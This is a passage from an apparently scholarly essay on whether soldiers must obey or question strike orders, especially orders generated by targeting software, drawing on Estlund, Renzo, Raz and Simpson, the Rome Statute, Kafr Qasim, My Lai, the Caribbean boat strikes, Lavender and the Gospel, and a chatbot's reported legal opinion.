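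On Estlund's theory, even a good procedure has authority only within a "range of error". Soldiers need not obey an order that would be far from just even if the facts were as the authority states them, such as an order to torture. They also need not obey if the authority's view of the facts is far from a reasonable conclusion from the evidence. Within those limits, Estlund says, a soldier might have to attack a civilian whom the authority has mistaken, not too unreasonably, for a combatant, after contesting the order if there is a way to do so. An order to strike a grain store that the staff have mistaken for an arms dump would be a similar case.

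Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who holds that soldiers do wrong by fighting for an unjust cause, rejects this. In a passage that Estlund quotes, he argues that some acts are so objectionable that even just and important institutions cannot make them permissible, and that executing someone you know to be innocent is certainly one of them. In *Killing in War* (2009), he calls the opposing view "moral alchemy" because it lets people gain a right to kill outsiders by forming political relations among themselves. He thinks a soldier who is unsure about a war should presume against fighting. Estlund answers that McMahan must either tell the jailer to release the embezzler after five years or explain why only death makes a difference.

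Renzo has a better reply to Estlund than McMahan's. The prisoner lives under the court's authority and arguably has to accept its honest mistakes, for the same reason that the jailer does. The families near the warehouse have never lived under the captain's government and have no duty to accept its mistakes. The jailer's case is therefore weak support for a duty to bomb them, though this does not show that the captain must refuse.

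### Permitted and forbidden obedience

The argument resumed in a symposium in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2025). Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, distinguishes two positions. According to Permitted Obedience, a wrongful military command can sometimes make it permissible for a soldier to kill someone they would otherwise wrong by killing. According to Forbidden Obedience, a soldier must refuse orders to kill if the killings would be serious injustices.

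Estlund defends the first position only in conditions that favour authority. He assumes that those in command have done all that anyone could expect to avoid an unjust war, and have considered all the significant evidence available to the soldier. He also assumes that they reasonably believe the enemy is in the wrong and poses a great threat that only killing can remove, and that the killing would be permissible if they were right. Even then, he concludes only that each side relies on an intuition the other does not share, so neither can treat its own view as obvious.

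Renzo, whose position falls between the two, argues that soldiers have a real duty to obey an order that is an honest mistake. But a soldier who is confident enough that the order is mistaken may weigh the victims' lives against that duty, and the lives will normally outweigh it. Estlund objects that this confidence threshold ignores how bad the mistake is. A soldier whose evidence fell just short of it would have to obey even an order that contributed to the collapse of civilisation. Renzo replies that some wars may be necessary to prevent such a collapse, and a state could not fight them if its soldiers refused whenever they were unsure.

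Severity does matter to Renzo earlier, when subordinates decide whether to scrutinise an order. He doesn't want them to investigate every order, but he thinks they must actively scrutinise one if they have reason to suspect an error that could cause grave injustice. The more likely and serious the mistake, the more scrutiny they owe.

Other philosophers doubt that the problem can be solved this way. Kutz, another contributor to the symposium, thinks the soldier faces a tragic choice and does wrong either way. Venezia and Sánchez Brígido argue in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) that neither Estlund nor Renzo has shown that soldiers are bound to fight in unjust wars. Even Estlund, who gives orders more authority than anyone else in this dispute, expects soldiers to ask whether the procedure behind an order deserves their obedience.

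### An order that nobody examined

Raz and Estlund were writing about human authorities. Extending their arguments to targeting software is an inference that neither draws in these works.

An order can replace the captain's own weighing of reasons if following it makes the captain more likely to do what those reasons require, on Raz's account, or if it comes from a procedure that is entitled to decide, on Estlund's. A commander who approves forty buildings in an hour without opening a file has not made the list more accurate, so the captain does better by obeying only if the ranking was already good. The captain also cannot assume that somebody else has considered whether the warehouse holds weapons, unless testing the program counts as considering it. If the order meets neither condition, the captain still has to weigh the reasons against the strike, and the captain's duty is greater than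 it would have been if the staff had studied the file.

Renzo's rule about scrutiny supports the same conclusion. A missing human check is a reason to suspect error, and an error here could kill the people in and around a grain store.

On Renzo's reading of Raz, an order excludes the reasons that the commander was *meant* to consider, so a defender of strict obedience might argue that a lazy commander's order excludes as much as a careful one's. The argument holds for a single lapse by a usually careful officer, because the captain still does better overall by deferring to that officer, but it fails when approving lists unread has become routine.

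Others will object that an elected government and a sworn oath give an order all the authority it needs, a view close to Huntington's. Estlund's example of deciding guilt by popularity vote is a good answer. Such a vote can be fair and lawful, but it doesn't morally justify the jailer in carrying out the punishment, because nobody voting was trying to find out who was guilty.

A greater duty to weigh the order need not lead to a refusal. The captain can start by asking whether anyone has looked at the warehouse independently of the program, and the staff could answer that in one line on the order. Estlund also suggests a ground for disobeying that the captain could use, which is that the procedure did not take into account something that would have left the decision without justification or excuse. Live video of families moving into the warehouse could be such a consideration, whether or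 not software had chosen the target.

### When the program is more accurate than the staff

The system may be better than the people it replaces. If officers who override it are wrong more often than they are right, by Raz's test they should stop overriding it, and a human check would get more people killed. This is a serious objection, and it would take experiments to find out how often it applies.

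But a program can be more accurate than the staff and still lack evidence that the captain has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine out of ten buildings the program flags are weapons stores. Before looking, the captain should put the odds that the warehouse is one at nine to one. The captain then watches people carry bedding inside, and judges this ten times as likely at a building that is not a weapons store as at one that is. The odds fall to nine to ten, slightly worse than even. The captain can therefore have good reason to doubt the program without being a better analyst than it is.

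The program also assesses only whether the target is a weapons store. Even a perfect record of identifying weapons stores would not show whether destroying this one is worth the lives of the people next door. An order replaces the captain's judgement on that question only if somebody has considered it.

Accuracy also helps the captain only if the captain can find out about it. An excellent program whose record is secret would fail the condition Placani describes, because the captain could not tell it apart from a poor one. Armed forces could often fix this by telling crews how well the program has performed on similar targets.

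### Advice that nobody can follow

The accuracy objection is harder to answer when a machine's advice is useful because people would not have thought of it. Simpson begins *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* with the second game of a 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move astonished the commentators. The program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, recalled thinking that it was "just bad". Later commentary treated it as the move that won the game.

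Simpson expects military decision support systems to show "unpredictable brilliance", sometimes making good recommendations that break the usual principles. For example, a program might recommend sending a tank into a town where doctrine calls for infantry, because it has calculated that enemy infantry are almost certainly absent and that a fast tank can dislodge the enemy before they finish preparing positions that cover a vital bridge. The commander may see only a proposal that looks reckless. Since the commander can't judge the plan by the principles it breaks, they can rely only on what is known about the system's general reliability. A commander who rejects every surprising plan gives up much of the advantage of having the system.

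Simpson draws conclusions from this that weigh against the inference about unexamined orders. Responsibility shifts from the commander to the people and institutions that tested and authorised the system. A commander who uses it as directed deserves neither blame for a bad result nor praise for a good one. If the armed force knows that the system's plans achieve more at less risk to its own personnel and to civilians, the commander has a duty to adopt them. Simpson accepts that a patient may turn down a better treatment because no one can explain it, since the risk is the patient's own. He thinks commanders may not reject a better plan for that reason, because they would be risking other people's lives.

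He is right that examining a recommendation doesn't require following its reasoning. A commander who knows that engineers have tested the system thoroughly, and checks that this battle resembles the tests, has made a real effort to get the answer right. On Estlund's account, that might be enough to make an error an honest mistake.

It is less clear how often war allows that kind of testing. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, and a later version of the program, AlphaGo Zero, played 4.9 million games against itself. Simpson acknowledges that a force never trains against its actual enemy, who will adapt, and that outside a game the choice of what a program should maximise matters a great deal.

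Simpson's argument also suits plans better than targets. The value of an inspired manoeuvre may lie in a combination that no human can assess in advance, but whether a warehouse holds weapons is a question of fact. If a program flags a building that no analyst would have suspected, the staff can send a drone to check, which takes some time but doesn't lose the insight. Targeting also puts at risk the families near the warehouse, who did not accept danger as Simpson notes soldiers did when they joined up. He requires that autonomous weapons pose less risk to non-combatants than an army without them would, and as little as the technology allows.

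### The commander's signature and the unchecked informant

A commander who adopts the program's output has certainly given an order, so it may seem that the order is like any other and that none of this concerns the captain. The commander has to answer for the order, and so do staff who pass it on. Montrose (2013), in *Unjust War and a Soldier's Moral Dilemma*, argues that a staff officer who knowingly puts an illegal act into the form of an order is responsible for it, however far away the fighting is.

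But a commander can adopt a list without examining it. A commander could examine the system once and then order crews to strike every building above a certain score. The score would then work like a red light, and how much deference the order deserved would depend on the thought behind the rule. Somebody would have to have chosen the cut-off for good reasons, tested it in similar towns and kept checking it. Continued checking can't be assumed, since Congress's auditors found uncertainty about monitoring.

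Commanders have also always acted on intelligence they could not check. A bomber crew in the Second World War never met the person who interpreted the reconnaissance photographs, and few people think every such crew had a special duty to doubt its orders. This objection shows that the machine itself is not the source of the problem, since an order based on one unverified informant has the same weakness as an order based on a machine's ranking that nobody read.

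Software makes the weakness easier to overlook. The photo interpreter had looked at the photographs, and an officer could call to ask how sure they were. A program can produce forty targets in the time that call would take, and there may be nobody who can answer the same question about them. But a well-tested program with a known error rate may be more trustworthy than a paid informant with a grudge, and the captain would then have more to consider when judging an order based on the informant.

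## Unlawful orders: the part of the duty that law enforces

Criminal courts demand less of the captain than Renzo's rule about scrutiny does. A court trying a soldier who obeyed an order mainly asks whether the soldier knew the order was illegal, or whether it was manifestly unlawful, meaning that a reasonable soldier would plainly have seen it was illegal. If neither is true, the soldier may still have a moral duty to weigh the order, but courts rarely enforce it.

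### The rules

Under article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, obeying an order does not normally excuse a crime. Garraway (1999), in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, gives the text and its history. Garraway, a British Army lawyer, was a delegate at the Rome conference. Obedience relieves a soldier of responsibility only if all three of these conditions hold:

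- The soldier had a legal obligation to obey.
- The soldier did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Under the article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the excuse applies mainly to war crimes.

States have changed their minds several times about whether obeying orders excuses a crime. A leading textbook of 1906 held that when commanders ordered crimes, only the commanders were answerable. After the First World War, a German court ruled that subordinates could assume an order was legal unless everybody knew it was not. In 1945 the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal abolished the defence of superior orders, allowing judges only to reduce the sentence. But its drafters had the leaders of Nazi Germany in mind, and the Soviet delegate wondered whether such people could be said to carry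 out orders. Later tribunals, which tried less senior people, softened the rule.

Article 33 covers punishment and does not require anyone to refuse an order. For that duty, lawyers look to customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Rule 154 of the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law requires every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Under rule 155, obedience does not relieve subordinates of criminal responsibility if they knew the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so. *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict* (Green, 1993) also treats the duty to disobey as customary law.

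The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) sets out the American rules. Obedience is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. Under the manual, they need not screen orders for questionable points of legality and may presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge that it is not. The duty to refuse is also limited when a subordinate "is not competent to evaluate whether the rule has been violated".

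Australia has two tests. For war crimes, it uses wording close to article 33, reproduced in CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order*, and the accused has to point to some evidence for the defence. For offences against military discipline, the Defence Force Discipline Act excuses people who obeyed an unlawful order if they did not know it was unlawful and "could not reasonably be expected to have known". The second test may demand more of a soldier, since a court could reasonably expect people to know what they could have learned by asking one obvious question.

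Some orders are illegal without being plainly so. A US soldier who obeys one in good faith has a defence. Refusing one is no offence, because the crime is disobeying a *lawful* order, but a military judge decides only afterwards whether the order was lawful, so a soldier who refuses risks conviction. A captain who cares only about staying out of prison will therefore nearly always do better to obey a doubtful order to fire.

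### Kafr Qasim and My Lai

The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from the Israeli trial over the killings at Kafr Qasim. On 29 October 1956, as Israel went to war with Egypt, the army brought forward the evening curfew in a group of Arab villages near the Jordanian border, with orders to shoot anyone found outside. The head of Kafr Qasim, one of the villages, learned of the change about half an hour before it took effect, when hundreds of people were still away at work. Border Police stopped them as they came home and killed nearly fifty, including women and children.

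An officer had raised this problem at the battalion's briefing. According to the trial evidence, the battalion commander answered with an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on him". Platoon commanders in neighbouring villages had the same order, and most let the late workers go home.

In 1958 a military court convicted eight men. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that the illegality of such an order should fly above it "like a black flag". He meant an illegality that is obvious and revolting to anyone whose eye is not blind and whose heart is not corrupt. The longest sentence was seventeen years, but all eight were free within a few years. Another court tried the brigade commander and fined him a token sum.

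On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley claimed that his captain had ordered him to kill everyone there, which the captain denied. The U.S. Court of Military Appeals' *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973) records that a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 "infants, children, women, and old men" and of assaulting a child of about two with intent to murder. The judge had told the jurors to consider whether Calley was acting under orders, whether he knew the orders were unlawful and, if not, whether a person of ordinary sense would have known.

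Calley's lawyers wanted a more lenient test, and Darden, one of the three appeal judges, agreed. In his dissent in *United States v. Calley*, he objected that the existing test was too strict for combat. He said it allowed courts to convict people whose training had made them eager to follow orders or reluctant to challenge a superior, as well as people who lacked ordinary sense. Both criticisms are partly fair, but they do not seem to help Calley. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner in his platoon, testified that Calley had ordered him to fire on villagers in a ditch and that he had refused. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between American troops and fleeing villagers, told his gunners to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out.

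At both places, soldiers with much the same orders and information acted very differently, so those who fired cannot plausibly say that nobody could have seen what was wrong. They were looking at unarmed people. Halevy's test depends on what a soldier can see, and the captain at the ground station can see a roof and a yard.

### Lawful orders that do harm

The manifest-illegality test does not help a soldier whose order is lawful but damages the common good. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) considers American officers who receive a series of lawful orders that together weaken the constitution. Shulkitas compares them to a welder working on a ship's hull, who cannot tell from any single seam what the ship is for. He opposes refusing such orders because that would put the officers' judgement above the elected government's. He proposes "deliberative friction", in which an officer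 puts a credible constitutional concern in writing to the commander and copies in an inspector general, while the commander still decides whether to go ahead.

Targeting can raise the same problem. Suppose a program finds forty warehouses that hold some weapons and most of a town's food. Each strike might be lawful by itself, yet together they could starve the town. The captain who hits the ninth warehouse sees only that strike. On Aquinas's account, whoever planned the series has failed the community that the war was meant to protect, even if no single order in it was manifestly unlawful.

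American courts leave soldiers very little room for such objections. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order. When Captain Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an army doctor, refused to serve in the 1991 Gulf War, the court held that the duty to disobey covers only acts so clearly criminal as to leave "no rational doubt". Courts have also repeatedly declined to rule on whether a president's deployment of troops was legal. So soldiers who refuse to fight in a war they are convinced is unjust, as Vitoria said they must, can expect to be convicted.

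In a survey described in Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience and Resignation*, just over 87% of lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents at war colleges said that strategic-level officers could sometimes disobey a lawful civilian order that was immoral or unwise. About three quarters of them were in the Army. Holding that view is very different from risking a court-martial over it, but the result suggests that many senior officers understand their duty more broadly than the law defines it.

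### When the error is in the software

The test also misses illegality that depends on hidden facts. Garraway's example is the ban on bullets that expand in the body. Few private soldiers could recognise such a bullet, so he thinks the real wrong is issuing them, and that it would be harsh to convict a soldier who used them in good faith. He defends article 33 partly to protect soldiers who obey an order that is illegal because of facts known only to their superiors.

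Suppose the order to strike the warehouse looks lawful, but the program has mistaken a grain store for an arms dump. The captain would probably not need article 33. Deliberately attacking a civilian building is a war crime, but the captain meant to attack an arms dump, and if a mistake of fact rules out the required intent, there is no crime to excuse. Article 51 of the Italian Penal Code addresses such mistakes directly. It makes people who carry out a criminal order liable unless a mistake of fact led them to believe the order was legitimate (Sergio, 2026, *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*).

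*Guidance orders coercive orders* (Vallini, 2026) distinguishes orders that coerce subordinates from orders that guide them. An order to strike a listed building does both, because it tells the captain what to do and implies what the building is. The captain's excuse is the same whether the false information came from a program, an informant or a blurred photograph.

The captain's reliance on the program can rule out the gravest charges even if it was unreasonable, because an honest but careless mistake is generally enough to defeat a charge that requires intent. But a captain who realises from the live video that the building is a shelter can no longer claim to be attacking a weapons store, whatever score the program gave the building.

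Carelessness matters more for lesser charges. Reliance on the software looks unreasonable if the captain ignores contrary evidence on the screen, knows that the program has never been tested in this kind of town, or skips a check that the unit's procedures require. Under US military law, skipping the check could count as dereliction of duty through neglect, which carries up to 18 months' confinement if somebody dies as a result. The Orders Project's sourcebook shows that the duty can come from a regulation, a standard operating procedure or a custom of the service. An army that wanted captains to question target lists could therefore require this in its procedures and punish those who failed to do it. Without such a requirement, a captain who trusts the list has probably not neglected any duty that a court would recognise.

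The commander who approves the whole list has much more reason than the captain to expect a mistake. In the invented example from earlier, nine out of ten flagged buildings really are weapons stores, so the captain, firing once, has a one in ten chance of hitting the wrong kind of building. A commander who approves forty strikes should expect about four such mistakes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. Under the Rome Statute, knowledge includes awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which comes close to describing the commander's position.

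Being nearly certain that a target list contains mistakes probably does not make a commander a war criminal. Every commander of a long air campaign has known that some of the intelligence was wrong, and courts have not treated that knowledge alone as an intention to attack civilians. But it would be odd for that commander to check less than a captain who is ninety per cent sure that a single building is a valid target.

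### Does the duty survive in a new form?

*Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, a brief by the Australian legal scholar Walker-Munro that accompanies a 2023 journal article, argues that autonomous military systems will not significantly change the duty to disobey but will "mutate it into a new form". This includes systems that only give advice. The duty requires soldiers to be aware that they might receive an unlawful order and to be willing to ask whether it is legal. With these systems, he thinks, they must also learn how the machine interprets information and makes recommendations, and take reasonable steps to validate its output before anyone issues an order. For example, surveillance from the ground, the air or a satellite could confirm what an uncrewed system reports. He warns that a system's past reliability does not guarantee its future performance.

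He is right that the legal test still applies. A machine's recommendation does not turn a massacre into a lawful attack, and a soldier who can see that an order is criminal must refuse it, whether a person or a machine proposed the target.

The new form of the duty is harder to find in existing law. Walker-Munro accepts that soldiers may presume an order is lawful if it shows no clear illegality and comes from a superior acting within their competence. An order to strike a building that software has wrongly labelled a weapons store meets both conditions. The American manual expressly says that subordinates need not screen orders. Walker-Munro's statement that people on the ground should be constantly vigilant for bad recommendations therefore describes what a good soldier would do, and perhaps what the law ought to require, but a captain who is not vigilant will seldom be convicted for it.

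The captain can also do little to validate the machine's contribution before the order, because the captain becomes involved only when the order arrives. Walker-Munro recognizes this at least in part, since he wants commanders to have that contribution verified before they issue orders. His comparison with flying also suggests that the checking falls to others. People trust an autopilot without understanding it, he says, because it is highly reliable. But passengers rely on engineers, regulators and crash investigators to check it, and a plane crash cannot be kept secret, whereas a wrong strike on a grain store may be recorded as the destruction of an arms dump.

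So the captain still has the legal duty to refuse unlawful orders, but fewer occasions to act on it. If more of what makes a strike wrongful is inside the program, fewer unlawful orders will look unlawful to the person who fires, and the captain will be legally excused for more mistakes. Whether ignorance also excuses the captain morally is a separate question.

### The boat strikes

Americans have been arguing about unlawful orders since September 2025, when US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean and Pacific that they suspected of carrying drugs. On 18 November, six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former intelligence officers, released a 90-second video telling troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. Carpenter and Santoso (2025) report in *Just follow orders or obey the law* that President Trump called this "seditious behavior, punishable by death".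 One of the six, Senator Elissa Slotkin, said that serving troops had told her they were worried about their own liability.

According to The Nation (2026), the video became more urgent ten days later, when the Washington Post published an investigation of the first attack, in which a second missile had killed survivors in the water. The White House confirmed the second strike and maintained that it was lawful.

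An order to kill the survivors of a sunken boat is much easier to judge than an order to sink the boat. The Pentagon's manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. The legality of sinking the boat depends on whether the United States is in an armed conflict with the traffickers, as the administration maintains, and a gunner cannot work that out by looking at the boat. If there is an armed conflict, some of the people aboard may be lawful targets. If there isn't, killing them is probably murder.

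Campbell (2026) reports in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* that the campaign had killed 223 people in at least 68 strikes by late September 2026. Ben Saul, the UN's independent expert on counterterrorism and human rights, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were murders under international law and that the campaign could amount to crimes against humanity. Article 33 treats every order to commit a crime against humanity as manifestly unlawful. If the campaign did amount to such crimes and a case reached the International Criminal Court, even a junior gunner could not use obedience as a defence, though the gunner could still plead ignorance of the facts. Such a case is a remote prospect for now because the United States has not joined the court.

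It is uncomfortable to call an order manifestly unlawful after lawyers have argued about it for a year. An Air Force special operations veteran told Campbell that a door gunner may "know barely anything about what's going on" except that the targets are some kind of drug traffickers. Wes Bryant, a former strike controller who later led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, pointed out that a planned strike also involves intelligence staff, commanders and lawyers, any of whom can object. On Vitoria's account, those people had the stronger duty to examine the campaign.

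### The price of refusing

Under US military law, willfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command carries up to five years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge, or death in time of war. Courts seldom impose the maximum, but Campbell reports that refusing an order the military considers lawful can bring immediate punishment and end a career. In *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk*, Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue that even leaders need to be able to raise legal concerns without fear of retaliation.

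The charge for disobeying an order depends partly on who gave it. The more serious offence, disobeying a superior officer's command, requires the superior's personal involvement. A serviceman named Ranney lost his driving privileges on base after a drunk-driving arrest, but the revocation went out automatically, without the responsible officer's knowledge. In 2009 the highest US military court held that ignoring the revocation was not disobedience of a superior officer's command, though it did support a conviction on a lesser charge.

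Military law already gives somewhat less weight to an order that nobody personally decided to give, but no court seems to have applied this reasoning to targeting software. If one did, a commander who signed the target list would probably count as personally involved, however quickly they signed it. But if the commander had only set a standing rule that crews should strike every building above a certain score, a captain who refused would probably face the lesser charge, with a maximum sentence of six months or two years depending on the type of order.

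Some troops try to leave instead. The New Republic's *Conscientious Objectors Trying to Flee Military Skyrocket Under Trump* describes a centre that normally helps about 50 would-be conscientious objectors a year and had helped about 140 since the Iran war began in February 2026. One service member had loaded weapons onto aircraft in the Caribbean without knowing whether they would be used on civilians. Mann-Shafir reports in *As Morale Sags, More Military Service Members Are Having a Crisis* that most people contacting such groups cited the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. These figures come from organisations that support objectors, and they count requests for help rather than refusals. US law recognises only objectors who oppose all war, so a soldier who objects to one campaign or one target list does not qualify.

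### What troops say they would do

Carpenter and Santoso, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab, surveyed 818 active-duty US troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, before the boat strikes began. Only 9% said they would obey any order, while another 9% did not know and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80% understood their duty to uphold the constitution and humanitarian law, a figure that seems to include everyone who gave none of those three answers. But even Calley might have said he would not obey just any order, so that answer is weak evidence that a soldier understands the duty.

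When asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, about a quarter of respondents wrote of orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 8% mentioned immoral orders. Just over 40% gave specific examples, most often harming civilians, which 26% of the sample named without prompting. More of them appealed to international law than to US law. These examples are the kind of case Halevy described, in which the soldier can see that the order is wrong.

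Troops were less firm about particular orders. When asked about specific crimes, such as torturing prisoners, shooting civilians or starving them to death, or launching a nuclear attack on a city, between a third and a half said they would disobey. Of those who got the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. In another part of the survey, reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

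Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do with an officer shouting at them. Some respondents said they would avoid open refusal by asking questions, going absent or "becoming violently ill". The effect of question order is more useful, because it compares troops answering the same question. If a few minutes' thought about the law can change the answers of 13 people in a hundred on bombing a city, what soldiers have just read probably affects how they respond to an order. A targeting screen that shows only a score and a countdown may have the opposite effect to Carpenter and Santoso's reminder, but their published results do not cover orders based on software.

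### A chatbot as legal adviser

On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gave its workforce, including soldiers, access to Google's Gemini. Within days, according to Futurism's *Strike One*, someone who appeared to work for the Pentagon had asked it about a commander who orders a missile strike on a suspected drug boat and then a second strike on two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot's answer described the second strike as "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey". The evidence is a screenshot posted on Reddit. It is believable because the answer matches the Pentagon's own manual, but it could easily have been faked.

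The chatbot makes no legal difference for an order like that one. A person of ordinary sense should know without asking anyone that killing shipwrecked survivors is a crime, and soldiers who obeyed the order would be equally guilty whether or not they had consulted the chatbot.

A program's advice could matter more when an order's illegality is less obvious. A soldier who actually knew that the order was unlawful has no defence, and a saved conversation in which the program called it illegal would be evidence against them at trial. It would not be conclusive, because being told that an order is illegal isn't the same as knowing it, especially when the source makes mistakes. Still, a soldier worried about liability might decide it was safer not to ask, which is the wilful blindness that Vitoria suspected in soldiers.

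Courts might also expect soldiers to find out more if they have the chatbot. Under the Australian discipline test, a prosecutor could argue that a soldier with a legal research tool could reasonably be expected to have used it. The argument is weaker in the United States, where troops don't have to screen orders. It also fits badly with the idea of manifest illegality, because an order isn't manifestly illegal if a soldier has to look up whether it is lawful.

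An AI's assurance that an order is lawful should not excuse much either. In a case arising from the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the highest US military court held that a soldier's belief that an order is lawful, even if reasonable, does not make it lawful. A soldier could still argue that a person of ordinary sense would have been misled too, and in a borderline case an official program's approval might support that argument. But describing the facts differently can change the answer, and GenAI.mil now also offers versions of ChatGPT and Grok, so the soldier could keep asking until one of them approved the order.

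The captain at the ground station would get little help from any of these chatbots. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes the platform's Gemini as cleared for controlled but unclassified information, and real strike orders are usually classified. Even on a secure system, the captain could only type in the order's claim that the building was a weapons store. The chatbot would then give a legal opinion about a weapons store, though the building might actually be full of grain.

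## Knowing enough, and having the time, to judge an order

A captain who bombs a grain store because the order called it a weapons store will probably escape conviction. Many people would excuse the captain morally as well, since it seems unfair to blame someone for what they had no way of knowing. If they are right, targeting software may excuse a great many soldiers, because it can hide the reasons for an attack and leave little time to ask about them. The argument from ignorance goes like this:

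1. Soldiers deserve blame for carrying out a wrongful order only if they knew it was wrongful or could have found out.
2. Targeting software hides the reasons for choosing a target and shortens the time for review, so soldiers who act on its output neither know when an order is wrongful nor could find out.
3. So those soldiers do not deserve blame.

The conclusion is only about blame, so an army could accept it and still be wrong to issue orders that nobody lower in the chain of command can judge.

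### Ignorance a soldier could have avoided

The claim about blame is roughly right, but it matters when the soldier could have found out. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor did not know the risk because they had not read the latest issue of a medical journal, which explained it. Once the baby needs treatment, it is too late to read the journal, so if the doctor is to blame, it is for not reading it earlier. Smith calls this earlier failure a "benighting act".

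A captain with ninety seconds to judge an order may be in the same position. Perhaps nothing the captain could do in that time would reveal that the supposed arms dump is a grain store. The captain may then be blameless for the hurried decision but still at fault for arriving unprepared, for example after skipping last month's briefing on how the program confuses the two. The commander may also be at fault for never having asked whether the program makes that mistake.

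Gideon Rosen, another philosopher, argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that this kind of blame is rarer than it looks. He thinks ignorance is culpable only if it results from the person knowingly doing wrong earlier, for instance by skipping a check they knew they ought to make. Careless people often don't notice that they are being careless, so his view would excuse much of a targeting staff. That seems too lenient for soldiers, because armies write procedures and train people to notice their own carelessness. Vitoria and US military law both treat neglect as a fault. But even on Rosen's view, someone has a poor excuse if they see a warning that the evidence is out of date, know they should act on it and click past it.

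Nobody can look into everything, so the duty to inquire needs a limit. Renzo's rule ties scrutiny to how likely and how serious a mistake is, but what is lost while checking matters too. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a building is not a weapons store, a mistaken strike would kill twenty people, and a further check catches half of all mistakes. Each check then saves one life on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 20). Eighteen minutes with the file are therefore justified unless the delay would lead to more than one death on average. For most warehouses it would not, because they can't be moved. But if a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, a soldier may have to act on whatever is on the screen.

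The captain can't do most of this checking alone, but can ask the staff whether they have done it. A captain who had time to ask and didn't can hardly claim that the answer was unavailable.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Whether software leaves soldiers unable to learn enough to judge an order depends on the system and on how an army uses it. The best-known examples are two Israeli programs used in Gaza. Lavender proposes people to attack, and the Gospel proposes buildings. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, which relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

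Fortune (2024) reports that, according to those officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and its list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people at one point. Fortune could not verify the sources. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, Abraham writes that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers reportedly knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases.

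The Israeli military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but says that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. But the military disputes the account of the checks, and The Conversation quotes its reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. The same article cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that having a human review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all".

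The military's reply and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because the military described a rule and the officers described what happened in practice. If so, either officers broke the rule or the military did not enforce it. The review times and error rate are for Lavender, and the Gospel's may have been different.

If the officers told the truth, the argument from ignorance does not help them much. They did not know which names were wrong, but they knew that about one in ten were. They also knew that checking whether a target was a man could reveal when the program had marked a woman, but not when it had marked a man who was not a militant.

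The lack of time was not inevitable either. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Sixty officers could have spent eighteen minutes on each name in the same period. Eighteen minutes may still be too short to tell whether someone is a militant, and an army at war has other work for sixty intelligence officers. But if the 10% figure is right, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list, and it is hard to argue that the army could not spare the officers.

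### What three reviewers can check

The same arithmetic applies to any system that proposes targets faster than people can read the files. Suppose three reviewers divide the proposed targets between them and work a 12-hour shift without breaks, giving them 36 hours of review time in total. Assume also that a tenth of the proposed targets are wrong and that the reviewers catch half of those.

| Nominations in the shift | Time for each | Wrong nominations | Errors that pass |
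|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 18 minutes | 12 | 6 |
| 1,200 | 108 seconds | 120 | 60 |
| 4,800 | 27 seconds | 480 | 240 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that people catch as many errors in 27 seconds as in 18 minutes. If the army also wants all three reviewers to look at every file, as it might for a serious decision, each reviewer has nine seconds per file.

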